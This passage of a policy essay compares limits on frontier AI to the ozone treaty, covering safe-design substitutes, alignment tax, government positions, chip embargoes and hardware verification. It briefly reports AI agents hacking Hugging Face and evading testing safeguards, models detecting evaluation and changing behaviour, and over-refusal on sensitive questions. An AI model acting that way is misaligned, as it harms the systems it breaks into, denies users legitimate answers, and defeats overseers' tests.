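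Bengio also thinks that the design need not cost more than an ordinary model and might be more capable. Wiblin objected that, if so, AI companies would be investing heavily in it. Bengio replied that the mathematics was still unpublished and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. This is plausible, since DuPont also neglected its substitutes when it saw no market for them. Critics of Scientist AI also worry that it may arrive too late to matter.

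### Tool AI and narrow systems

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes to keep AI powerful but to avoid combining high autonomy, high generality and high capability in one system. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, calls the systems that remain "Tool AI". AlphaGo, which defeated the best human Go players, was extremely capable but could only play Go. A small language model can discuss almost any subject but is neither autonomous nor very capable. Systems with two of the three properties are more useful and more dangerous, and Aguirre would control them strictly.

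People would make the important decisions. Where a system acted on its own, its makers would have to state how likely it was to fail and justify that figure. Some guarantees might be mathematical proofs, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Such proofs are possible today for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre hopes that AI that writes proofs will make them possible for much larger programs.

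Aguirre thinks that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. People have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and many of the best systems for recognising speech or making scientific predictions are narrow. Better tools could help biologists speed up medical progress without replacing them. Aguirre concedes that cures for some diseases would come later, but argues that humanity can still have the benefits of more powerful AI once someone has made it safe. That is a good answer for someone choosing on behalf of humanity as a whole, but a poor one for a patient who would die in the meantime or a government that does not expect its rival to wait.

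*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how a treaty might allow narrow AI systems. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. But a technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it judged safe, even above that limit. People could also keep using existing models.

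Users replaced CFCs in a similarly piecemeal way, with different solutions for aerosols, electronics and refrigerators. With AI, a hospital might use one model to read scans, and a carmaker might use another to drive cars. These buyers would lose a single system that can take on unfamiliar tasks, including those for which nobody has built a narrow model. Narrow systems can also cause harm, since one that designs medicines might help to design poisons.

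Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities and imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and they do not claim that exemptions would fully offset these losses. They would lift the limits only under conditions such as a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. On their account, no safe substitute for superintelligence exists yet, and the treaty is meant to allow time to find one.

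A general model sold as tool AI can become an agent when someone adds a program that lets it take actions, so a company could sell a passive tool and leave its customers to make it autonomous. Anthony Aguirre's 2026 essay series (introduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*) therefore combines purpose-built tools with legal liability, limits on access and outside safeguards.

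### The alignment tax

A refrigerator maker could work out the cost of giving up CFCs by comparing the prices of two coolants. The closest equivalent for AI is the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance from making a system safe. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model whose score falls from 80 to 76 has an alignment tax of 4 points.

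Earlier research found that making a model safer can weaken its other abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. In another study, researchers trained a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, on two sets of safety examples, and the set that improved its safety more also reduced its general ability more. Improving a model's abilities can also weaken its safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that training models on examples of step-by-step reasoning can severely damage their safety.

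More recent work suggests that the size of the tax depends on the method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added specially written text to a model's initial training, which improved alignment with only a "marginal effect" on general capabilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts the tax as zero if a model reasons as well after safety training as before, and proposes a training method that aims for this.

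*The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured a different kind of tax by comparing how often 26 models refused sensitive cultural questions and less sensitive ones. One model with 32 billion parameters had a refusal rate 25 percentage points higher on the sensitive questions. But when models did answer sensitive questions, their answers were no less accurate after this training, with an average score of 0.48 for models without it and 0.66 for fully trained ones. Among the 17 trained models of known size, larger models did not have reliably larger gaps in refusal rates. This is mildly encouraging, because a tax that grew with size would be heaviest for frontier models.

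These figures are too narrow to show that AI has a safe substitute, as refrigeration did. Most of this training teaches current models to refuse harmful requests, which does not show that a far more capable system would stay under control. Scher and colleagues maintain that nobody knows how to ensure this, however much a company spends. Test scores also leave out the delay and expense of having people approve an agent's actions, or of holding back a model for further checks. The figures suggest that companies can manage today's precautions, but they are little help in estimating what a safe superintelligence would require.

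### How much value lies below the frontier

If buyers want capability itself, they would lose a great deal under a limit that held AI at its present level, but falling prices suggest that many might lose less than they expect. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 with this year's best model would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after, for the same quality. A firm satisfied with last year's best performance can therefore buy it for a small fraction of the original price.

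The same rate can be used to express an alignment tax as a delay. If safety measures doubled the cost of running a model, falling prices would offset the increase in a little over three months. A tenfold increase, the largest DuPont expected for its new coolants, would take about eleven months to offset.

But the estimate covers only scores that some model has already reached, so it doesn't apply to a buyer whose problem no existing model can solve. A treaty might also slow the fall in prices. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability about threefold each year. After two years, a training run at their limit would produce a model that today takes nine times that much computing to train. Their draft therefore restricts research on such methods. Cheaper chips could still lower prices, but probably not 13-fold a year.

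Pessimists can also reply that much of AI's value comes from being ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that AI has more immediate competitive consequences than climate policy. A hospital benefits from an accurate diagnosis even if another hospital has a better model, but an air force, a trading firm or a bank defending itself against hackers needs to match its opponents. A three-month delay could be serious for them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

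This reply is strong against limits on one country but much weaker against limits on all the main rivals, because if they all slow down equally, none falls behind. For military uses, a rival's restraint can substitute for more capability, as it did for missiles, provided that each side can check on the other. But a rival's restraint can't replace lost civilian benefits, such as new drugs. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, observes that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Narrow AI systems could provide some of these civilian benefits, but not all of them.

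### What AI companies would gain or lose

A few firms dominate frontier AI, as they did the CFC industry. One participant in the forum discussion noted that only a handful of companies make frontier models, in reply to the claim that the Montreal Protocol was easy. Governments would have few firms to watch, and those firms could more easily agree on what they wanted from a treaty.

AI companies have far more to lose than CFC producers did. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue and a smaller share of Hoechst's. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, and investors value them largely for what they expect future models to do. Google and Meta have other large businesses, so a limit on frontier AI would threaten a smaller part of their income. Aguirre expects AI to remain an enormous industry under such limits, with companies competing to make smaller models better and more specialised.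 Even if that is true of the industry as a whole, a company that has borrowed or raised money to build the largest models could still lose out.

Some companies could profit from a rule. A cap on training would spare the leaders the expense of the next model and protect them from being overtaken. Companies that had fallen behind might also welcome a cap, if it stopped the leaders from extending their lead. Expensive safety requirements would favour large firms over small ones. Oye and Maxwell would call these Stiglerian situations, in which a few firms have good reason to lobby for regulation.

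But no large company has a safe replacement to sell. Scientist AI comes from LawZero, a small non-profit, so it is closer to the alternatives to methyl bromide, which existed but had no powerful company behind them. Wiblin suggested to Bengio that a company losing the race might bet on Scientist AI to leap ahead, and Bengio found this plausible. If one did, it would have the same reason DuPont had to want rules against the older product.

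Competition from Chinese open-weight models makes this less likely. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run a model, modify it and usually remove its safeguards. Limits on American companies alone would send some customers to these models, much as CFC production might have moved to countries outside the Montreal Protocol. American companies that expected strict rules at home would therefore have reason to ask for international ones. But the Montreal parties could stop CFC shipments at the border, while a published model can spread over the internet in hours.

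Open-weight models also affect which products are profitable. Thin margins on CFCs gave DuPont a reason to prefer safer products. AI companies have thin margins on older models too, because customers can use free ones instead. They can charge more for their newest and most capable models, which are also the ones people most want to restrict. Thin margins therefore give AI companies a reason to prefer more hazardous products, the opposite of their effect on DuPont.

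Leaders of AI companies have warned about the danger themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, according to Scher and colleagues. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that such warnings demand urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. But the warnings don't commit the companies to accept binding limits. DuPont promised early on to stop making CFCs if they proved dangerous, yet it opposed restrictions for years. A company would show its position much more clearly by supporting a specific rule that prevented it from releasing a model it had already planned.

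### What would show that a substitute exists

The most direct test would be to train a Scientist AI with nearly as much computing power as a leading model. To count as a substitute, it would have to match ordinary models at the work customers pay for, including long tasks that an agent completes alone. If it were only good at forecasting and answering science questions, it would be a useful guardrail but not a replacement.

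Researchers would also have to show that the substitute was safer. They could examine its mistakes about harmful actions. Scattered mistakes would fit the assumption behind the theorem, but mistakes that repeatedly let through the steps of a single harmful plan would contradict it. Researchers could also train a hidden goal into a copy and see whether its explanations revealed the goal. Failing such tests would be more informative than passing them, because some current models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

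The best evidence on whether tool AI and narrow systems could substitute for frontier AI would be what customers buy. If most spending went to specialised models, or to general ones at least a year old, buyers would lose little from a limit at the frontier. The premise that customers want capability itself would look much stronger if they kept paying large premiums for the newest agents, even for routine work where they had no rival to beat. A rise in investment in safe designs, like the rise in patents on CFC substitutes after 1987, would suggest that AI companies saw a market for such designs.

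Even a good substitute would support a treaty only if inspectors could distinguish it from the system it replaced. A laboratory can identify a CFC from a small sample. But to confirm that a company was running a Predictor and not an agent, inspectors would have to see the code around the model and the actions it could take, and the company or its government might want to keep those secret even if the company was complying.

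## Who would want and who could enforce limits on frontier AI

Nobody yet sells a safe substitute for frontier AI, so a treaty limiting it would require governments to give something up. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's four types of state, from pushers to draggers, give a first estimate of which governments would agree. For frontier AI, the abatement cost in their theory is what a country would lose by holding back its most capable models. The evidence comes mostly from official statements in autumn 2026, many of which are about testing and supervising frontier AI. Those measures require a government to give up much less than limits would.

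### Where governments stand

| Government | Abatement cost | Vulnerability, judged by official statements | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Low | Dragger |
| China | High | High | Intermediate |
| Britain | Fairly low | High | Pusher |
| European Union | Fairly low | High | Pusher |
| States without leading developers | Low, if they keep access to AI | High among those that have spoken, unknown for the rest | Pusher or bystander |

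The United States has the most to lose from limits on frontier AI. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that it has no incentive to constrain its AI industry because it hosts many of the world's largest AI companies. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). At the United Nations in September 2026, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He again opposed global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

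The United States has been more flexible in practice than this. In September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). These steps commit the United States to very little, but they suggest that it objects more to rules made by many countries than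 to a deal with its main rival.

China would also lose a lot under a cap on frontier AI, but how much is harder to judge. Its companies would lose their chance to overtake the American ones, but the cap would also stop the American ones from pulling further ahead. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). If he meant it, China is an intermediate, with a lot to lose with or without a cap. But Xi named no limit that China would accept, and Chinese companies are building large data centres with chips made in China. His government also complains about American controls on chip exports, so it gains from looking like the more responsible power.

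Britain is the clearest pusher among the larger countries. Its best-known AI developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so much of the cost of a limit would fall outside Britain. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

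Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, No 10, 2026) lists the compact's four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None would cap the size of training runs or the capability of models. In line with this milder programme, Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

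The European Union's position appears in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed it in September along with leaders from 20 countries, including Germany and Spain. They want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also want United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The EU already has a binding law, the AI Act, which puts extra duties on companies that train the largest models. Most of those companies are American, so the law shows that the EU will regulate, but not that it would accept heavy burdens itself.

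France, the home of the developer Mistral AI, was not among the signatories. In November it and five other governments signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. They probably would not have signed if they had expected the declaration to stop their next models. Britain signed neither document, possibly because Burnham hopes to act as an "honest broker", a role described in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

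Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova signed the September call. Countries like these have no frontier industry to protect, but a limit could still deprive them of new medicines or better teaching software, so the call asks governments not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. Their support for strict limits probably depends on that condition. Most of the world's governments have signed neither document, and many of them are probably bystanders.

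Neither of the two countries with the most advanced developers is a pusher. The theory therefore predicts agreements on testing and reporting, which pushers want and other countries can tolerate, but no early agreement on a cap. If the pushers went ahead alone, the theory would predict a treaty like the nuclear ban treaty, because they would be giving up models that few of them were going to build.

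### Why perceived danger is the least certain entry

Researchers could estimate vulnerability to ozone loss from skin cancer rates, but there is no comparable measure for AI. If people lost control of a superintelligence, every country might suffer, so actual vulnerability may hardly differ between countries. The differences in the table are in what leaders say they believe.

These governments' public positions also tend to suit their interests. The president of the United States, which leads in AI, sees little danger in it. China is behind, and its president talks about control. Britain has few frontier developers of its own and would gain influence by hosting the negotiations. All three may be sincere, but a government that had no fear of AI could have made the same statements for other reasons. Historians have checked what governments said in the ozone talks against internal assessments,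 but nobody outside these governments can do that for AI.

Beliefs can also change much faster than costs. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel then warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The September call refers to AI systems that evaded testing safeguards and broke into real systems. The hack may have helped turn some governments into pushers, though it did not change Trump's public position.

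Governments can also be divided about the danger, as the Reagan administration was over CFCs. The Business Times notes that some American policymakers have warned of a threat to humanity. If they prevailed, the United States would become an intermediate rather than a pusher, because its companies would still have as much to lose. But in the race models, agreement depends on the less worried of the two rivals, so this change of mind would matter more than any number of new signatures from countries that are already concerned.

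### A bargain between two

Barrett's repeated game gives some reason to prefer a deal between the United States and China to a treaty among many countries. How many countries can sustain full cooperation depends on the costs and benefits, but two countries can always sustain it, because in a two-country prisoner's dilemma the injured country always does better by punishing a cheat than by forgiving it.

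In Barrett's earlier example, cooperating costs a country 4 and gives each country a benefit of 3. A country that cheats gains 1 in that round but loses 3 in the next, when it must cooperate alone. This threat deters cheating if the other country notices the breach and the game continues. If either is uncertain, the chance of both happening must be at least one in three for the threat to work.

A race for superintelligence could easily fail this test. Suppose that each round of cheating brings some chance of a decisive lead, after which the rival can no longer punish the cheater, and that such a lead is worth 100 more than continued cooperation. Even if the rival is sure to detect and punish every failed attempt, cheating is worthwhile once the chance of a decisive lead is above about 2%. A government that feared losing control of what it built would value the lead less, and might not cheat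 even if the chance were much higher.

Punishment is also harder to arrange than in Barrett's game, where each round's pollution is separate. A government that has secretly trained a better model keeps the advantage after its rival finds out. To restore the balance, it would have to stop and let the rival catch up, or destroy the model and prove that no copy remained. A government a few months ahead might agree to this, but one with a large lead would have less reason to. Early detection therefore matters more for AI than the size of the penalty.

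An agreement between the United States and China would not bind other countries. Scher and colleagues expect that if the two stopped developing frontier AI without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They would need to police everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike those superpowers, which kept their own nuclear weapons, they would also have to restrain themselves.

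### Chips in place of trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol's members could refuse to trade CFCs with outsiders. The nearest counterpart for AI is to refuse outsiders the specialised chips needed to train frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that these chips have an even more concentrated supply chain than nuclear technology. Each dual-use product under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

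Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a new International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear plants, would certify countries that properly regulate frontier AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, followed by random audits of who holds the chips and later by controls built into them. Governments could use the same method at home by letting only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of chips.

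*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, describes a related system, in which an international organisation certifies national regulators, and those regulators supervise companies. Certified countries could refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export chips to them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes much further, because it aims to stop dangerous development everywhere, including in countries that never join.

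| Proposal | What a country must do | What happens to countries that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Regulate frontier AI to an international standard | They cannot import advanced chips |
| Trager and colleagues | Have its regulator certified | They lose export markets and perhaps chip imports |
| Scher and colleagues | Stay below fixed limits on training, restrict some research and admit inspectors | They lose chips and chip-making equipment, then face sanctions and visa bans, and in the last resort members disrupt their AI projects |

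The import ban would be the hardest to apply, because almost any product may have been designed or made with AI. Montreal's parties avoided a similar problem by not restricting goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. A ban on chip sales would be easier to apply, since chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and an exporter can withhold them without tracing anything through a supply chain. But it works only on countries that cannot make good chips themselves and do not already have enough of them.

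To control existing chips, the draft agreement would ban any collection more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would need roughly two years to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for a single training run, but only about a week to reach 10²², above which a developer must get approval. The rule would therefore do much more to prevent large secret training runs than moderate ones. It would also become less effective as training methods improved.

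Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and other states with significant power could join later. Scher and colleagues think that a small council could change the rules quickly, and that nearly all other states would follow the United States and China to gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This is hegemonic leadership by two rivals, who would supply a public good but could also impose terms that suited them.

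Disrupting another country's AI projects is also a far harsher penalty than any in the ozone treaty. It could start a war, particularly if the target had nuclear weapons, so outsiders might doubt the threat. The threat is most credible if members believe that the project endangers them all.

Other countries have some leverage. Aguirre urges every government to bar AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. The European Union is a large enough market for such a threat to matter. The Netherlands, which signed both of the autumn declarations, is home to ASML, the only company that sells the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Pushers could therefore penalize countries that refuse a treaty, but they would be acting against the United States, on which most of them depend for AI and military protection.

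### China's own chips

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and it tightened the restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. This shows that Washington is willing to bear the cost of an embargo, which makes a future threat more believable. But the American controls serve to keep the United States ahead, and China cannot end them by accepting a safety rule, whereas a country could escape Montreal's trade restrictions by joining the treaty or meeting its terms. To turn the chip controls into an incentive to cooperate, Washington would have to offer chips in return for verified restraint, and so give up part of its lead.

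The value of that offer would depend on how well China can manage without American chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took one month on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months on all of Horinger. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

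Comparing two sites cannot establish the gap between two countries, since Chinese companies can also use several data centres or rent chips abroad. The estimate still suggests that the United States has leverage over how fast China can advance at the frontier. It has much less leverage over whether China could break a strict treaty. DeepSeek's R1 model already exceeded the draft agreement's ceiling, and Horinger could exceed it many times over. No chip embargo now possible would keep China below that ceiling, so China would have to agree to it.

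If China stayed outside a Secure Chips Agreement, it could also supply chips to countries that failed to get a certificate. Huawei has few chips to spare for now, but each year of growth in its output would weaken the embargo. Chip supply therefore gives more reason to negotiate with China soon than to expect to coerce it later.

Belfield's proposal also assumes that better AI will continue to require much more computing power. He accepts that the proposal would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites. Outsiders would then no longer need the product that members withhold.

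### Inspecting AI without exposing it

AI seems to fall in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, along with cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Its distinguishability is low because a model that finds flaws in software can help repair a power grid or attack one, and it runs on the same chips in both cases. Its integration is high and rising because businesses, hospitals and armed forces all use AI. An inspector in a data centre might therefore see a company's most valuable model, its customers' data or a military project.

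But negotiators can choose to limit something easier to check, as they did when they capped missile launchers instead of missiles. A limit on the size of training runs would apply equally to military and civilian models. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a country had and whether it was using them to train a new model or run an old one, but not what the model was for. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which intelligence agencies can look for from outside. Distinguishability is therefore better for this kind of limit than for AI in general, though still worse than for missile silos. Integration stays high, and for that combination the theory favours a treaty that relies on intelligence and tightly restricted inspections.

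Several proposals would use the chips themselves to limit what inspectors learn. In one that Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a training run that its owner has not reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) explore a more ambitious design in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would share a sealed, tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which would monitor the chip and could block forbidden uses. The second processor would also issue statements, which other governments could verify, that the chip had followed or would follow a certain rule. Like the scanner at the Soviet missile factory, it would show whether a country was complying with the treaty without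 revealing much else.

It is hard to get rivals to trust the same device. Governments could adapt security chips already on sale, but manufacturers design those chips for commercial risks and rush them to market. Outside reviewers might also miss a deliberate weakness. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency hid weaknesses in two American encryption standards, so China would have reason to be wary.

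Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could instead design a new device together and justify each choice to one another. Or each side could supply one of two processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each side could also build the cases for the other's chips, so that each wants the cases it builds to be impossible to open. Duplicating parts might raise the added cost from perhaps 5% to 10% of a chip's price, which is small compared with what a government would pay for a lead in AI.

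Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Suppose they took apart one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. The chance is over 99% for 5,000 tampered devices, but only 0.1% for a single one. Sampling would therefore work well against a secret training project, which needs many chips. It would do little to prevent the theft of a finished model, since Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough for that.

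No government could have used this system when they described it in April 2025. Parts of it existed, including commercial security chips and open-source designs such as OpenTitan, but there was no complete device that rival states had examined and accepted. Later that year, Scher and colleagues still listed tamper-resistant controls among the things members of their proposed coalition would develop. Until those controls were ready, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. A treaty signed soon would therefore begin with the kind of inspection that governments find most threatening.

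Chip-based verification would also miss some of the research the draft forbids, because researchers can work out a better training method on paper or with a few chips. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find such research, and these are likely to work much better in countries where scientists can speak freely. An American government would face strong objections if it had to enforce the ban at home with only weak evidence that China was doing the same.

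### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much under present conditions. They argue that rivals cannot trust each other to limit military capabilities, international institutions are weak, and companies have more knowledge and resources than the officials who supervise them. A lasting system may therefore emerge only when a crisis makes inaction clearly worse than cooperation. Chatham House, the British institute that published their paper, lists three possible crises: a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, and an accident that shows people had less control over a model than they believed.

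The history of ozone offers some support for the idea that a crisis helps bring about agreement, since governments agreed on cuts only after scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole. In the table, a crisis raises perceived vulnerability, the entry most open to change. The Hugging Face hack and the declarations that followed look like a small example.

The same example shows the limits of the argument, because governments already inclined to regulate AI made stronger statements while the United States continued to reject global rules. A crisis may also lead governments to want more AI. In November 2026, attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed of the attack suggested that they had used AI tools. He ordered a review of cyber defences across government, which was sensible but did nothing to limit frontier models. An American government that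 blamed a rival for such an attack might speed up its own AI development.

Those who fear superintelligence most also object to waiting for a crisis, because the first serious loss of control might leave no government to learn from it. Waiting makes sense only if smaller disasters are likely to come first, and early enough for governments to act.

Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises mostly bring existing ways of cooperating into use and seldom create new ones, so they want governments to draft treaties, open private diplomatic channels and keep technical experts in contact before a crisis. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible conclusion. They thought competition between states ruled out deep cooperation for now, and that strengthening existing weak institutions was the most realistic way forward.

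By this standard, governments achieved more in the autumn of 2026 than their vague declarations suggest. The United States and China now have a dialogue and have agreed to create a channel for incidents, and Britain is offering other countries the help of its AI Security Institute. The largest gap is in verification. After a disaster, governments could adopt an already drafted treaty within weeks, but it would take years to design chips that rival governments trust and install them in enough data centres to matter.
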